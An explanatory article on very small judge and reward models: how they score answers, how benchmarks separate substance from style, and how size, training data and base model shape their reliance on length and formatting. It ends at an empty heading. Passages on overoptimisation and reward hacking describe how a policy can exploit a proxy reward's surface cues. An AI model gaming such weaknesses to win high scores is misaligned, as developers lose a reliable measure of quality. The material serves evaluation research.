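# What Very Small Judge Models Can and Cannot Detect in AI Responses

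## What is a tiny judge, and what counts as detecting something?

A judge is a model that scores another model's answers. Given a question, it either rates a single answer with a number or picks one of several answers. Developers of language models use judges when there are too many answers for people to check by hand. Most judges are themselves language models, some with the final layer replaced, and they range from about a hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to several hundred billion.

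A tiny judge has up to about two billion parameters. This cutoff is a convention, and researchers set it differently. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) counts models with up to 8 billion parameters as small, while *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) goes up to 14 billion. In practice, it matters more whether a tiny judge responds to the substance of an answer or only to its presentation, which depends partly on how it produces the score.

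### How an answer becomes a score

A language model turns text into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, updates it layer by layer, and normally uses it to predict the next word. A *reward model* replaces that last step with a scalar head, which has one weight for each number in the hidden state at the end of the answer. The head multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get the score. Anything the judge has computed about an answer can affect the score only through this sum. In *reward-lens*, a toolkit for examining such models, Nadaf (2026) writes the score as r = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w the weights and b the constant.

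The weights come from comparisons. Annotators, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard recipe, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) set out in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

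Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, for which the formula gives a 69% chance that an annotator would choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. This penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if they chose B, so the weights change more when they chose B.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Scales also differ between judges. Nadaf found that the typical gap between chosen and rejected answers was 4 to 10 units in one judge and 0.02 to 0.10 in another. More importantly, the training data do not record *why* the annotator chose A. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, a judge can lower its penalty just as well by responding to length as to accuracy.

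A different design starts from an encoder, a model trained to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) gave encoders of 150 million and 400 million parameters an instruction, two answers labelled 0 and 1, and a closing sentence with a blank for the number of the better answer. The number the encoder fills in is its verdict. Pan also tried a conventional classification head on the same encoders, which did worse. Some encoders do have a scalar head. The best known is a DeBERTa reward model of about 400 million parameters from the OpenAssistant project. It is old by the field's standards, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) still uses it as its "weak" judge.

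A *generative judge* writes its verdict as text. Wang and colleagues distinguish three tasks for such a judge: marking a single answer, choosing between two, and ranking a list. Laddha and colleagues vary how much the judge may write, allowing either ten tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a one-word verdict, or up to 8,192, enough to reason first. An ordinary chat model can act as a generative judge without further training, but a program has to extract the verdict from the text, which can fail. With ten tokens, a Llama model of one billion parameters gave no usable verdict about 6% of the time. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also observed in *RewardBench 2* that generative judges tend to give the same mark to several candidates.

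In *SLMJury*, the judge sees the correct answer next to the one it is marking. The results therefore measure how well the judge compares answers, which it can do well without being able to answer the question itself.

### What the scores are for

The model whose answers the judge scores is called the policy. In the simplest use, best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score, without any change to the policy. Developers also use scores to filter data, keeping high-scoring examples for later training. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) applied a panel of small judges, including one with 360 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, to a set of sentence pairs and kept only the examples on which every judge agreed. Filtering with one judge left 17,982 examples, and filtering with three left 7,905. In routing, a system uses a score to help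 choose which model or agent should handle a request.

The most consequential use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The judge's score is then the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is a stronger or checked score that represents the quality developers want. The two can diverge as training goes on, a problem called overoptimisation. To track how far a policy has moved, researchers use the *KL divergence*, which is the average difference between the log-probability the policy now gives its own answers and the log-probability it gave them at the start. Zero means no change. Many training runs subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point; Malik and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.05.

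All of these uses call the judge many times. Laddha and colleagues calculate the cost of a commercial judge as N × (αB_in + βB), where N is the number of judgments, B_in and B are the input and output tokens per judgment, and α and β are their prices per token. In one training run by Wang and colleagues, a single pass over 12,000 prompts with eight answers each needed 96,000 scores. Pan argues that the case for small judges is strongest outside training, because later use of the policy recoups the cost of a large judge in a training run, whereas filtering, routing or supervising a running model adds a cost to every request. *OSReward* (2026), which covers judges for agents that operate computers, adds that small charges per call accumulate even within a training run.

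The team behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open language model, replaced a 235-billion-parameter judge that needed four server nodes with a 27-billion-parameter judge that fits on one. The smaller judge was at least as accurate on three benchmarks. The small judge in *OSReward* has 9 billion parameters. Neither result is much evidence about judges a tenth the size of these or smaller.

### Three meanings of "detect"

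In the weakest sense, a tiny judge detects a factual error if the error is *readable* from the judge's internal activations. To test this, researchers freeze the judge and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its hidden states. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for six features, including correctness and verbosity. On one judge with 2 billion parameters, the probe classified answers as correct or incorrect with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 58.8% on a plain language model of the same size. However, a probe on a judge with 7 billion parameters also scored exactly 74.5%, and probes on several judges of different sizes scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. These identical scores suggest that some probes may simply have learned to answer with the most common label, so the higher accuracy on the 2-billion-parameter judge may not reflect a gain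 from its training.

Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and the scalar head may not use it. *Claim Laundering* (2026) documents this gap in models that judge whether an AI agent's last action took effect. On phone tasks where the agent's record included a claim of success, the models' scores separated real success from failure barely better than chance (0.51 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Probes on the hidden states reached 0.77 to 1.00 across all the situations tested. Those models judge actions, so applying the finding to judges of written answers is an extrapolation, though a natural one given how the scalar head works. Nadaf found a related problem in two reward models of 8 billion parameters. The internal components that seemed to contribute most to a score were not the ones that changed it most when replaced, although that test used only one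 pair of answers per category.

On a stronger reading, a judge detects a feature if its *score moves* when the feature changes. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature is a misleading test of this, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. *RATE* instead uses a language model to rewrite each answer, with the aim of changing only the feature. Because the model also changes other things, such as fixing typos, the method rewrites each answer twice, for example from negative to positive and back again, and compares the two rewrites, neither of which has the typos. The average difference in score estimates the causal effect of the feature, provided that the accidental edits are the same in both directions and add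 to the score separately from the feature.

But a score can move in the right direction and still be useless. For someone relying on a judge, detection should mean that the *score follows quality* even when surface cues are equal or favour the worse answer. Surface cues are features of an answer's form, such as length, lists or stock phrases, that one can see without knowing whether the content is right.

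*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how much these readings can differ. On a question about Schrödinger's cat, a judge with 8 billion parameters gave 4.48 to a short answer that correctly links the thought experiment to quantum superposition. It gave a higher score, 4.66, to a false answer that links the experiment to quantum entanglement and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

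The error lowered the judge's score, but by too little to offset the effect of the extra clause. Liu and colleagues also scored the false answer without that clause, so that it differed from the true one by a single word, and it got 4.47, which is 0.01 below the true answer. Since the judge computes its score from the hidden state, the error must have left some trace there too, though this doesn't show that a probe could find the same trace across many questions. With the clause, the false answer scored 0.18 above the true one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the true answer has a 50.2% chance of beating the short false answer and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one. Best-of-2 selection between the true answer and the long false one would therefore return the false one.

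That is one chosen example, from a judge well above the tiny range. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem across a set of school mathematics questions with the 400-million-parameter DeBERTa judge. When the answers had their ordinary lengths, averaging 171 words for correct ones and 184 for incorrect ones, the judge performed at chance. When the researchers padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words, it picked them at a high rate. Testing it only on the padded answers would have wrongly suggested that it could check arithmetic.

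A correct verdict doesn't always show what a judge detected. Huo and colleagues describe a judge that gave 1.23 to an accurate answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to an inaccurate one. The accurate answer was also much shorter, so we can't tell from the scores whether accuracy or length made the difference.

### How the benchmarks separate substance from style

RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, consists of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The judge scores the two answers separately and earns a point if it scores the chosen one higher, so random guessing gives 50%. The main sections cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Many pairs in the ordinary chat section compare a strong model's answer with a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca's, so good style and good content tend to go together. The harder section includes polished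 answers to a slightly different question from the one asked. Pan's encoders saw both answers at once, which the official procedure does not allow, and Pan acknowledges that their results are not strictly comparable with the leaderboard.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. These categories are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, and focus (whether the answer addresses the question). The sixth, Ties, covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on both whether every right answer outranks every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

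Wang and colleagues tested untrained generative judges of about one billion parameters or fewer, which scored below 25% on average across four of the categories. Some wrong answers in the factuality category contain errors that a model was told to insert, and Malik and colleagues found that judges have more trouble with errors that arose naturally. The benchmark's scores predict downstream best-of-n results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. They predict reinforcement learning results much less reliably, especially when the judge and the policy come from different base models.

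Neither benchmark varies style systematically. RM-Bench does. For each prompt Liu and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong answer, for the most part from the same language model, and wrote each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. Every right version then meets every wrong version, nine comparisons in all, with chance at 50%:

- **Easy**: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
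- **Normal**: both have the same style.
- **Hard**: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A judge that responded only to elaborateness would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as a coin toss, so the three scores need to be read separately. A judge that responded only to correctness would score the same on all three. Real judges fall in between, and in 2024 even a leading one scored only 46.6% on Hard.

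The Hard condition is especially severe for chat questions, where a right answer of about 40 tokens can be paired with a wrong one of nearly 490. Among the detailed plain-text chat answers, the wrong ones average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so a judge that prefers longer answers is at a slight disadvantage even in the Normal condition, where the styles match.

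## What does a judge lose when it is made smaller?

The effect of a judge's size is hard to isolate because small and large judges usually also differ in training data and in base model, the language model a developer starts from. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come close in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They turned four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion (B) parameters, and three Llama models, with 1B, 3B and 8B, into reward models with a scalar head. They trained all seven on the same 26 million preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry penalty.

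### Style and substance at four sizes

RM-Bench, which crosses right and wrong answers with three styles, shows most clearly what changes. These are the accuracies of the Qwen3 judges, in per cent:

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
| 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |

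A judge with thirteen times as many parameters is 1.6 points more accurate when the right answer has the more elaborate style, and 15.3 points more accurate when the wrong answer does. The smallest judge gets 45% of these Hard comparisons wrong, but a developer who tested it only on pairs where the right answer is the more elaborate one would see almost no reason to use a larger judge.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about one to one and a half points. The rise from 0.6B to 8B is far outside that range, but the rise from 4B to 8B may not be. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), 529 of the prompts are mathematics, 228 are code and 441 concern safety. Only the 129 chat prompts test factual errors in open-ended answers, so the Hard score mostly reflects other skills.

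A shrinking gap could mean that larger judges respond less to style, or that they pick up more of the substance. A rough calculation can separate the two. It converts each accuracy to log-odds, the natural logarithm of right verdicts divided by wrong ones, which is the scale on which differences in Bradley–Terry scores work. Suppose that correctness contributes an amount q in favour of the right answer, and that style contributes an amount s, which helps on Easy and hurts on Hard. Then:

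q = (Easy log-odds + Hard log-odds) / 2

s = (Easy log-odds − Hard log-odds) / 2

For the 0.6B judge, the Easy log-odds are ln(90.3/9.7) = 2.23 and the Hard log-odds are ln(54.8/45.2) = 0.19, which gives a correctness weight of q = 1.21 and a style weight of s = 1.02. For the 8B judge, q = 1.64 and s = 0.79, so correctness counts for about a third more and style for about a quarter less. The calculation is crude because it treats every pair of answers as equally difficult, but it predicts Normal accuracies of 77% and 84%, close to the measured 78.0% and 85.7%.

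The two changes also happen at different sizes. Well over half of the total gain in q has occurred by 1.7B, where q is 1.49. The 1.7B judge's s is 1.10, no lower than the 0.6B judge's, and the drop in s comes between 1.7B and 4B. If this holds for other model families, judges near the top of the tiny range notice many more errors than the smallest ones do, but style sways them just as much.

Huo and colleagues' probes on the hidden states are not reliable evidence of the same split, because their verbosity scores are also suspiciously identical. Probe accuracy on verbosity is exactly 82.2% on several judges from 2 to 13 billion parameters. In a harder version of the test, with three labels per feature, accuracy on correctness rises from 43.3% for a 2B judge to 51.5% for an 8B judge from the same developer, while accuracy on verbosity barely changes, from 62.1% to 63.0%. This comparison is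 no more reliable, because another 2B judge and a 13B judge also score exactly 62.1% on verbosity.

### Which abilities shrink most

RewardBench 2 breaks the loss down by category. The last two columns correct the scores of the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges for guessing:

| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 0.6B, corrected | 8B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 44 | 73 |
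| Precise instruction following | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 20 | 32 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 62 | 69 |
| Safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 79 | 92 |
| Focus | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | – | – |

The correction assumes that a judge can identify the good answer on a share k of the prompts and guesses at random among the four candidates on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 25) / 75, with the score in per cent. For factuality, k is (58.2 − 25) / 75 = 44% for the 0.6B judge and (79.8 − 25) / 75 = 73% for the 8B judge. For safety, k is (84.4 − 25) / 75 = 79% for the 0.6B judge and (94.0 − 25) / 75 = 92% for the 8B judge.

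The small judge's raw score is 73% of the large judge's on factuality and 90% on safety. After correcting for guessing, these figures fall to 61% and 86%. The correction formula assumes that a judge that can't identify the right answer picks each candidate equally often. If the wrong answers look better than the right one, such a judge scores below 25%, and the formula understates how often a judge can identify the right answer.

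Smaller judges keep more of their ability in mathematics than in factuality. In mathematics, the 0.6B judge keeps 90% of the 8B judge's corrected score. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs with objectively right verdicts, both judges score 82.1% in mathematics, while the smaller one trails by 7.8 points on knowledge and 14.3 on coding. JudgeBench is noisy, though; the 4B judge scores lower on it overall than the 1.7B judge. The base model probably explains part of the mathematics result. The 1B Llama judge scores 59.6% on RewardBench 2 mathematics, 12 points below the smaller Qwen3 judge trained on the same pairs.

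Smaller judges had little accuracy to lose on precise instruction following, which means obeying constraints such as "answer without the letter u", because most large judges do badly on it too. A 70B judge trained on older data scored 41.9%, about the same as the 0.6B judge. On safety, part of a high score may come from recognising how refusals are worded.

The score falls most in Ties, the category where each question has several right answers, dropping from 72.9 to 34.0. A low score means that the judge ranks some wrong answers above right ones, or that its scores for two right answers differ by as much as its scores for a right and a wrong one. Malik and colleagues included the category because, in reinforcement learning, such uneven scores would reward a policy as much for settling on one arbitrary right answer as for being right at all. Ties has only 102 prompts, so the exact figures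 are uncertain, but a drop of 39 points is too large to be noise.

### What the base model and the data can make up for

The 8B Llama judge, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. On Hard it beats the 8B Qwen3 judge by 16.4 points, slightly more than the gap between the 8B and 0.6B Qwen3 judges. By the calculation above, its s is 0.81, about the same as the 8B Qwen3 judge's 0.79, but its q is 2.67 against 1.64. Style affects the two 8B judges' verdicts about equally, but correctness outweighs style more often for the Llama judge.

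This advantage disappears at smaller sizes. The 3B Llama judge scores 67.8% on Hard and the 4B Qwen3 judge 67.9%. The 1B Llama judge, at 57.8%, falls between the two smallest Qwen3 judges. It isn't clear why only the 8B Llama judge has an advantage. The training data may suit it especially well. The team chose training pairs in rounds, each time looking for pairs similar to those its current judge got wrong, and an early version of the final judge used this same Llama model. The 8B judge remains competitive with newer ones. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists it at 92.8% on RM-Bench as a whole, compared with 91.5% for a newer judge built on a 27B model.

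Better data can also help a tiny judge outscore much larger ones. Before this series, the same developer released a judge built on a 27B Gemma model, 45 times the size of the smallest Qwen3 judge. It scores 88.9% on Easy and 42.1% on Hard, so the 0.6B judge beats it by 12.7 points on Hard, where style misleads. A 70B judge from another developer scores 54.0% on Hard, slightly below the 0.6B judge.

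Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to how they selected the pairs. Human annotators labelled a core set, using a search engine to check facts and a language model to run any code. Language models then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide, and automatic filters checked the remaining pairs against reward models and language models. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting judge. But an 8B judge trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs already outscored the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion parameters. In a single round of selection, labels from language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, and human labels added 2.3.

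The content of the data matters as well as its quality. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B Llama model on two different preference sets. The model scored 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% on focus with one set, and 62.5% and 92.3% with the other. When they trained on both sets combined, moving from 8B to 70B raised factuality from 74.3% to 81.3%. Changing the data therefore shifted factuality by 12.9 points, compared with 7.0 for the larger model.

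These judges all have at least 7 billion parameters, and size seems to matter more below that. The 0.6B Qwen3 judge scores 21.6 points lower on factuality than the 8B one. Still, its 58.2% is close to the 60.6% that Malik and colleagues got from a 7B Qwen model with the less factual of their two sets.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 base models with between 0.5 and 10 billion parameters, using the same training data for each. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. In a formula fitted to predict how good a judge each model would make, parameter count was one of five useful predictors, along with the model's results on two coding tests, a safety test and an instruction-following test.

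Their results also repeat the Easy and Hard pattern on a different benchmark. On RewardBench's ordinary chat section, where the response with the better style also tends to be the better response, all 40 judges scored roughly 90% to 95%. Their scores differed more on the harder chat section. A judge built on the raw Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.9% on ordinary chat and 53.7% on harder chat, while one built on a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions scored 95.3% and 70.8%. The better starting point had roughly the same effect as adding parameters in the Qwen3 series, improving accuracy on the difficult comparisons and barely changing it on the easy ones.

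Ranking judges by size can be misleading. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that a 3B judge ranked 23rd on the September 2025 RewardBench leaderboard and an 8B judge ranked 24th. A 2B judge from the same developer as the 3B one ranked 40th.

### Can 400 million parameters judge reasoning?

Pan's encoders seem to work well even when they are very small. On RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.2% and the 150-million-parameter one scored 83.3%. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters scored 90.6%. The old DeBERTa judge, also with about 400 million parameters, scored 38.5%.

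Pan trained these encoders as separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, so whoever uses them has to know in advance what kind of question is coming. The reasoning specialists were trained only on reasoning pairs, about 54,600 of them, using DoRA, a method that limits training to a small, structured change to the weights. A single 400-million-parameter encoder that Pan trained on all three domains together scored 76.7% on reasoning, below even the 150-million-parameter reasoning specialist.

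DeBERTa's score of 38.5% is a reason to suspect that the specialist recognises what right answers in this benchmark look like instead of checking the reasoning. A judge that can't tell right from wrong should score about 50%, so the lower score suggests that DeBERTa favoured some feature of the wrong answers. That feature is unlikely to be their mathematics, since Fein and colleagues found that the same judge performed at chance on school mathematics when the answers had ordinary lengths. The right and wrong answers in this section probably differ in form. If so, a judge whose training data favoured the opposite form could score well above 50% without checking the reasoning.

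At least one candidate is known, which is RewardBench's convention of placing the final result after the heading "# Answer". *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists this convention among the benchmark's drawbacks and adds that its design favours judges trained on preference data from GPT-4. Pan used a version of the training data without the questions known to overlap with the benchmark, but the two could still share formatting habits.

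Pan's set-up raises two further doubts. The judge sees both answers at once, which makes any difference in layout easy to spot, though it also makes it easier to find the line where two solutions diverge. Pan also searched over learning rates, numbers of frozen layers and wordings of the instruction, but describes no separate validation set for choosing among them. If the benchmark guided the choice, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

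Other results suggest that the specialists do not rely only on a simple cue. The encoder trained on all domains saw the same reasoning pairs, so it should probably have learned such a cue too, but it scored 14.5 points lower. The 400-million-parameter specialist also beat the 150-million-parameter one by 8 points, a larger gap than one would expect if both only had to notice a heading. The specialists most likely use both real comparison and surface cues, in unknown proportions. Testing the specialist on mathematics in RM-Bench's Hard condition would help to separate the two, but Pan reports results only for RewardBench.

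The comparison with DeBERTa shows that parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a judge performs. Pan's specialist is about the same size as DeBERTa but scores more than 50 points higher on reasoning. In chat, DeBERTa does better, scoring 82.8% to the specialist's 78.8%. One extra pass of training on ordinary conversations raised the specialist's chat score to 83.9%.

### Trained judges and prompted ones

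A developer can also skip the training and simply ask a small chat model which answer is better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this on RewardBench with three of the Qwen3 sizes that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained. They showed each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first position could not help. The table gives the average of the four sections for the prompted models, next to the RewardBench score of the trained judge of the same size:

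| Size | Prompted, verdict only | Prompted, reasoning first | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.9 | 62.0 | 85.2 |
| 1.7B | 67.6 | 77.9 | 90.3 |
| 4B | 79.1 | 89.7 | 93.4 |

The procedures differ because the trained judges score each answer separately, so small differences between columns mean little. But the advantage of training is much larger at the smaller size. A trained judge scores less than 4 points higher than a prompted model that reasons first when both are 4B, and 23 points higher when both are 0.6B.

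The prompted 0.6B model does worst where style and quality conflict. On the harder chat section it scores between 44.5% and 48.9%, whatever the prompt. Jayarao and colleagues tried adding worked examples, a marking guide and a model answer from a stronger system, and tried taking the best of several attempts, but none of these raised the score to 50%. Letting the model reason first didn't either, although it raised the score on ordinary chat from 64.0% to 83.0% and on the reasoning section from 51.5% to 70.3%. The 1.7B model also scores below 50% on harder chat when it gives only a verdict, but reaches 60.1% when it reasons first.

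On safety, the 0.6B model scores between 44.0% and 49.7% without examples and 56% to 58% with three to seven worked examples, although Jayarao and colleagues write that it fails to pass 50%. Even the higher scores are weak for a yes-or-no choice, and the examples multiply the computation about four to eight times. Reasoning first raises the score only from 47.8% to 48.1%.

Results are similar on RewardBench 2, where Wang and colleagues' untrained judges did no better than guessing. Larger generative judges can also score lower than a trained 0.6B one. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), several 4B generative judges, some using written marking criteria, averaged between 47.6% and 56.5%. The trained 0.6B Qwen3 judge averages 61.3% across all six categories, and 66.7% without Ties.

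## Why do length and formatting sway a small judge, and by how much?

The answers that people and models prefer tend to be longer and more heavily formatted than the ones they reject. A judge trained on those preferences can therefore lower its penalty by responding to form. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured the difference in four public collections of preference pairs. Each cell gives the figure for preferred answers, then the figure for rejected ones:

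| Collection | Who chose | Average words | Answers with lists, % | Answers with bold text, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 / 160 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 7.6 / 4.5 |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 15.0 / 10.8 | 2.4 / 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 3.2 / 2.6 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 42.8 / 16.8 |

The preferred answers are 13% to 36% longer on average. The gap is smallest in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these qualities separately reduced the influence of form on the result. The gap is largest in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared other models' answers with its own.

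Form is also easier to assess than content. A judge can detect that an answer is long or contains a list without knowing the subject, but it can't detect a wrong date unless it has learned the right one. Fein and colleagues trained probes to tell padded solutions to school mathematics problems from ordinary ones. On a judge with 0.6 billion parameters, the probe separated the two kinds perfectly. On the old DeBERTa judge, it ranked a padded solution above an ordinary one 84% of the time. The task was easy because the padded solutions were nearly three times as long, but the results clearly show that even very small judges can represent length.

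Machine-learning researchers call this kind of reliance *shortcut learning*. A model learns a rule that works on its training data and on similar tests but fails when the easy cue no longer predicts the right answer. The best-known account is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020). A related idea, *simplicity bias*, is that neural networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) showed that this can happen even when a more complex feature predicts the label better.

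*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to judges. It proposes that a judge loses information when it compresses many qualities into one number, partly because its capacity is limited. Verbosity and formatting are "survivor features", which get through the compression because they are easy to measure. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't predict how large the effect should be. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

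### What happens when two cues disagree

Suppose a judge can use only two cues, the answers' relative length and its own estimate of which answer is correct. In the training data, the longer answer wins 65% of the time. A tiny judge's estimate picks the winner in 60% of pairs, and a larger judge's does so in 85%. Suppose also that the two cues err independently.

The best weight for each cue is then the natural logarithm of its odds of being right:

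- **Length**: ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62
- **Correctness, as the tiny judge reads it**: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41
- **Correctness, as the larger judge reads it**: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

Bradley–Terry training pushes the difference between two scores towards the sum of these weights, because that sum gives the most accurate probability of winning. When both cues favour the same answer, the tiny judge's difference is 0.62 + 0.41 = 1.03, or a 74% chance that it wins. When the cues disagree, the tiny judge's difference is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21 in favour of the longer answer, or a 55% chance. The larger judge's difference in that case is 1.73 − 0.62 = 1.11 in favour of the answer it reads as correct, or a 75% chance.

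The tiny judge therefore always picks the longer answer, regardless of content. This is the best it can do on pairs like its training pairs, where it is right 65% of the time and would be right only 60% of the time if it relied on its assessment of the content. But it is wrong on every pair where the longer answer is worse, while the larger judge gets 85% of those pairs right. Both judges give length the same weight, and the larger one does better on these pairs only because it has better evidence about the content.

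The result also depends on the data. If the longer answer won only 55% of the time, the weight of length would fall to 0.20 and even the tiny judge would follow content. But if lists also matched the winner in 65% of pairs, independently of length, the two cues together would weigh 1.24, and a judge would need to assess correctness with about 78% accuracy to overrule them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as relying on several correlated surface features that each carry some information about quality. Because such cues overlap, their combined weight would be less than the sum of their separate weights.

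If the illustration is roughly right, judges of different sizes trained on the same data should do about equally well when form and quality favor the same response, but differ when form and quality conflict. The RM-Bench scores of the Qwen3 judges follow this pattern. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, found something similar with two Gemma judges trained on the same 70,000 pairs. On RewardBench's ordinary chat section, the 2B judge scored 97.8% and the 9B judge 96.4%, but the 9B judge led by 63.4% to 54.8% on harder chat and by 82.9% to 66.2% on reasoning.

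Real judges are less extreme than the illustration because some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose the tiny judge recognises the error with certainty in one pair out of five and guesses in the rest. Judging by content alone, it would still be right 60% of the time, but in that fifth of the pairs it can now choose correctly regardless of length. When the wrong answer is longer, it is therefore right in 20% of pairs instead of none, and its overall accuracy rises from 65% to 72%. The 0.6B Qwen3 judge exceeds that 20%, scoring 54.8% in RM-Bench's Hard condition.

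The illustration also treats the winning answer as the correct one, although annotators make mistakes. If they choose the correct answer in only 80% of pairs, a judge that recognises correctness 85% of the time will match their choice in only 71%, and the weight of its reading falls from 1.73 to 0.90. Annotation errors therefore make length relatively more important, even for a capable judge. Finally, the calculation assumes that training finds the best weights. If simplicity bias makes a judge rely on length more than the data justify, the illustration understates the effect of length.

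### How much length moves five judges

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share its training data: the Qwen3 judges with 0.6B and 8B parameters and the 8B Llama judge. The other two are DeBERTa and an 8B Llama judge from AllenAI, the institute behind RewardBench. The two Qwen3 judges are the best pair for comparing sizes.

For the length test, an 8B Llama chat model attempted each school mathematics problem 100 times, and the researchers took one right and one wrong solution to each. The same model then rewrote only the right solution at two to three times the length, with instructions to keep the answer the same. The table shows how often each judge preferred the right solution before and after the rewrite. The last column converts the change to log-odds, the scale used in the illustration.

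| Judge | Ordinary length, % | Padded, % | Effect of padding, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 0.4B | 49.5 | 83.7 | +1.66 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −0.61 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −0.83 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −0.37 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −1.21 |

DeBERTa is much like the tiny judge in the illustration, which gives length a large weight and correctness none. The researchers padded only correct solutions, so the test doesn't cover the more harmful case of a padded wrong one. If padding raised the scores of wrong solutions by as much, DeBERTa would choose an ordinary correct solution over a padded wrong one only about 16% of the time.

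The four newer judges instead mark padded solutions down, often enough that they prefer a short wrong solution to a long right one. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to training data that developers curated to remove a preference for verbosity. *BiasScope* (2026), a method for automatically finding biases in judges, defines length bias as a preference for either longer or shorter answers regardless of content.

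Some of the drop may be justified, because the 8B model that wrote the padding may have muddled some solutions or introduced new mistakes. But the drop ranges from 7.5 to 25 points across judges that saw the same solutions, so the quality of the padding can't fully explain it.

Judge size seems to matter little here. The 0.6B Qwen3 judge loses 11.8 points and the 8B one loses 13.9, a gap much smaller than the differences among the three 8B judges. The contrast between DeBERTa and the 0.6B judge also suggests that recent training data can reverse the direction of length bias even in a very small judge.

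### Why a correlation with length can mislead

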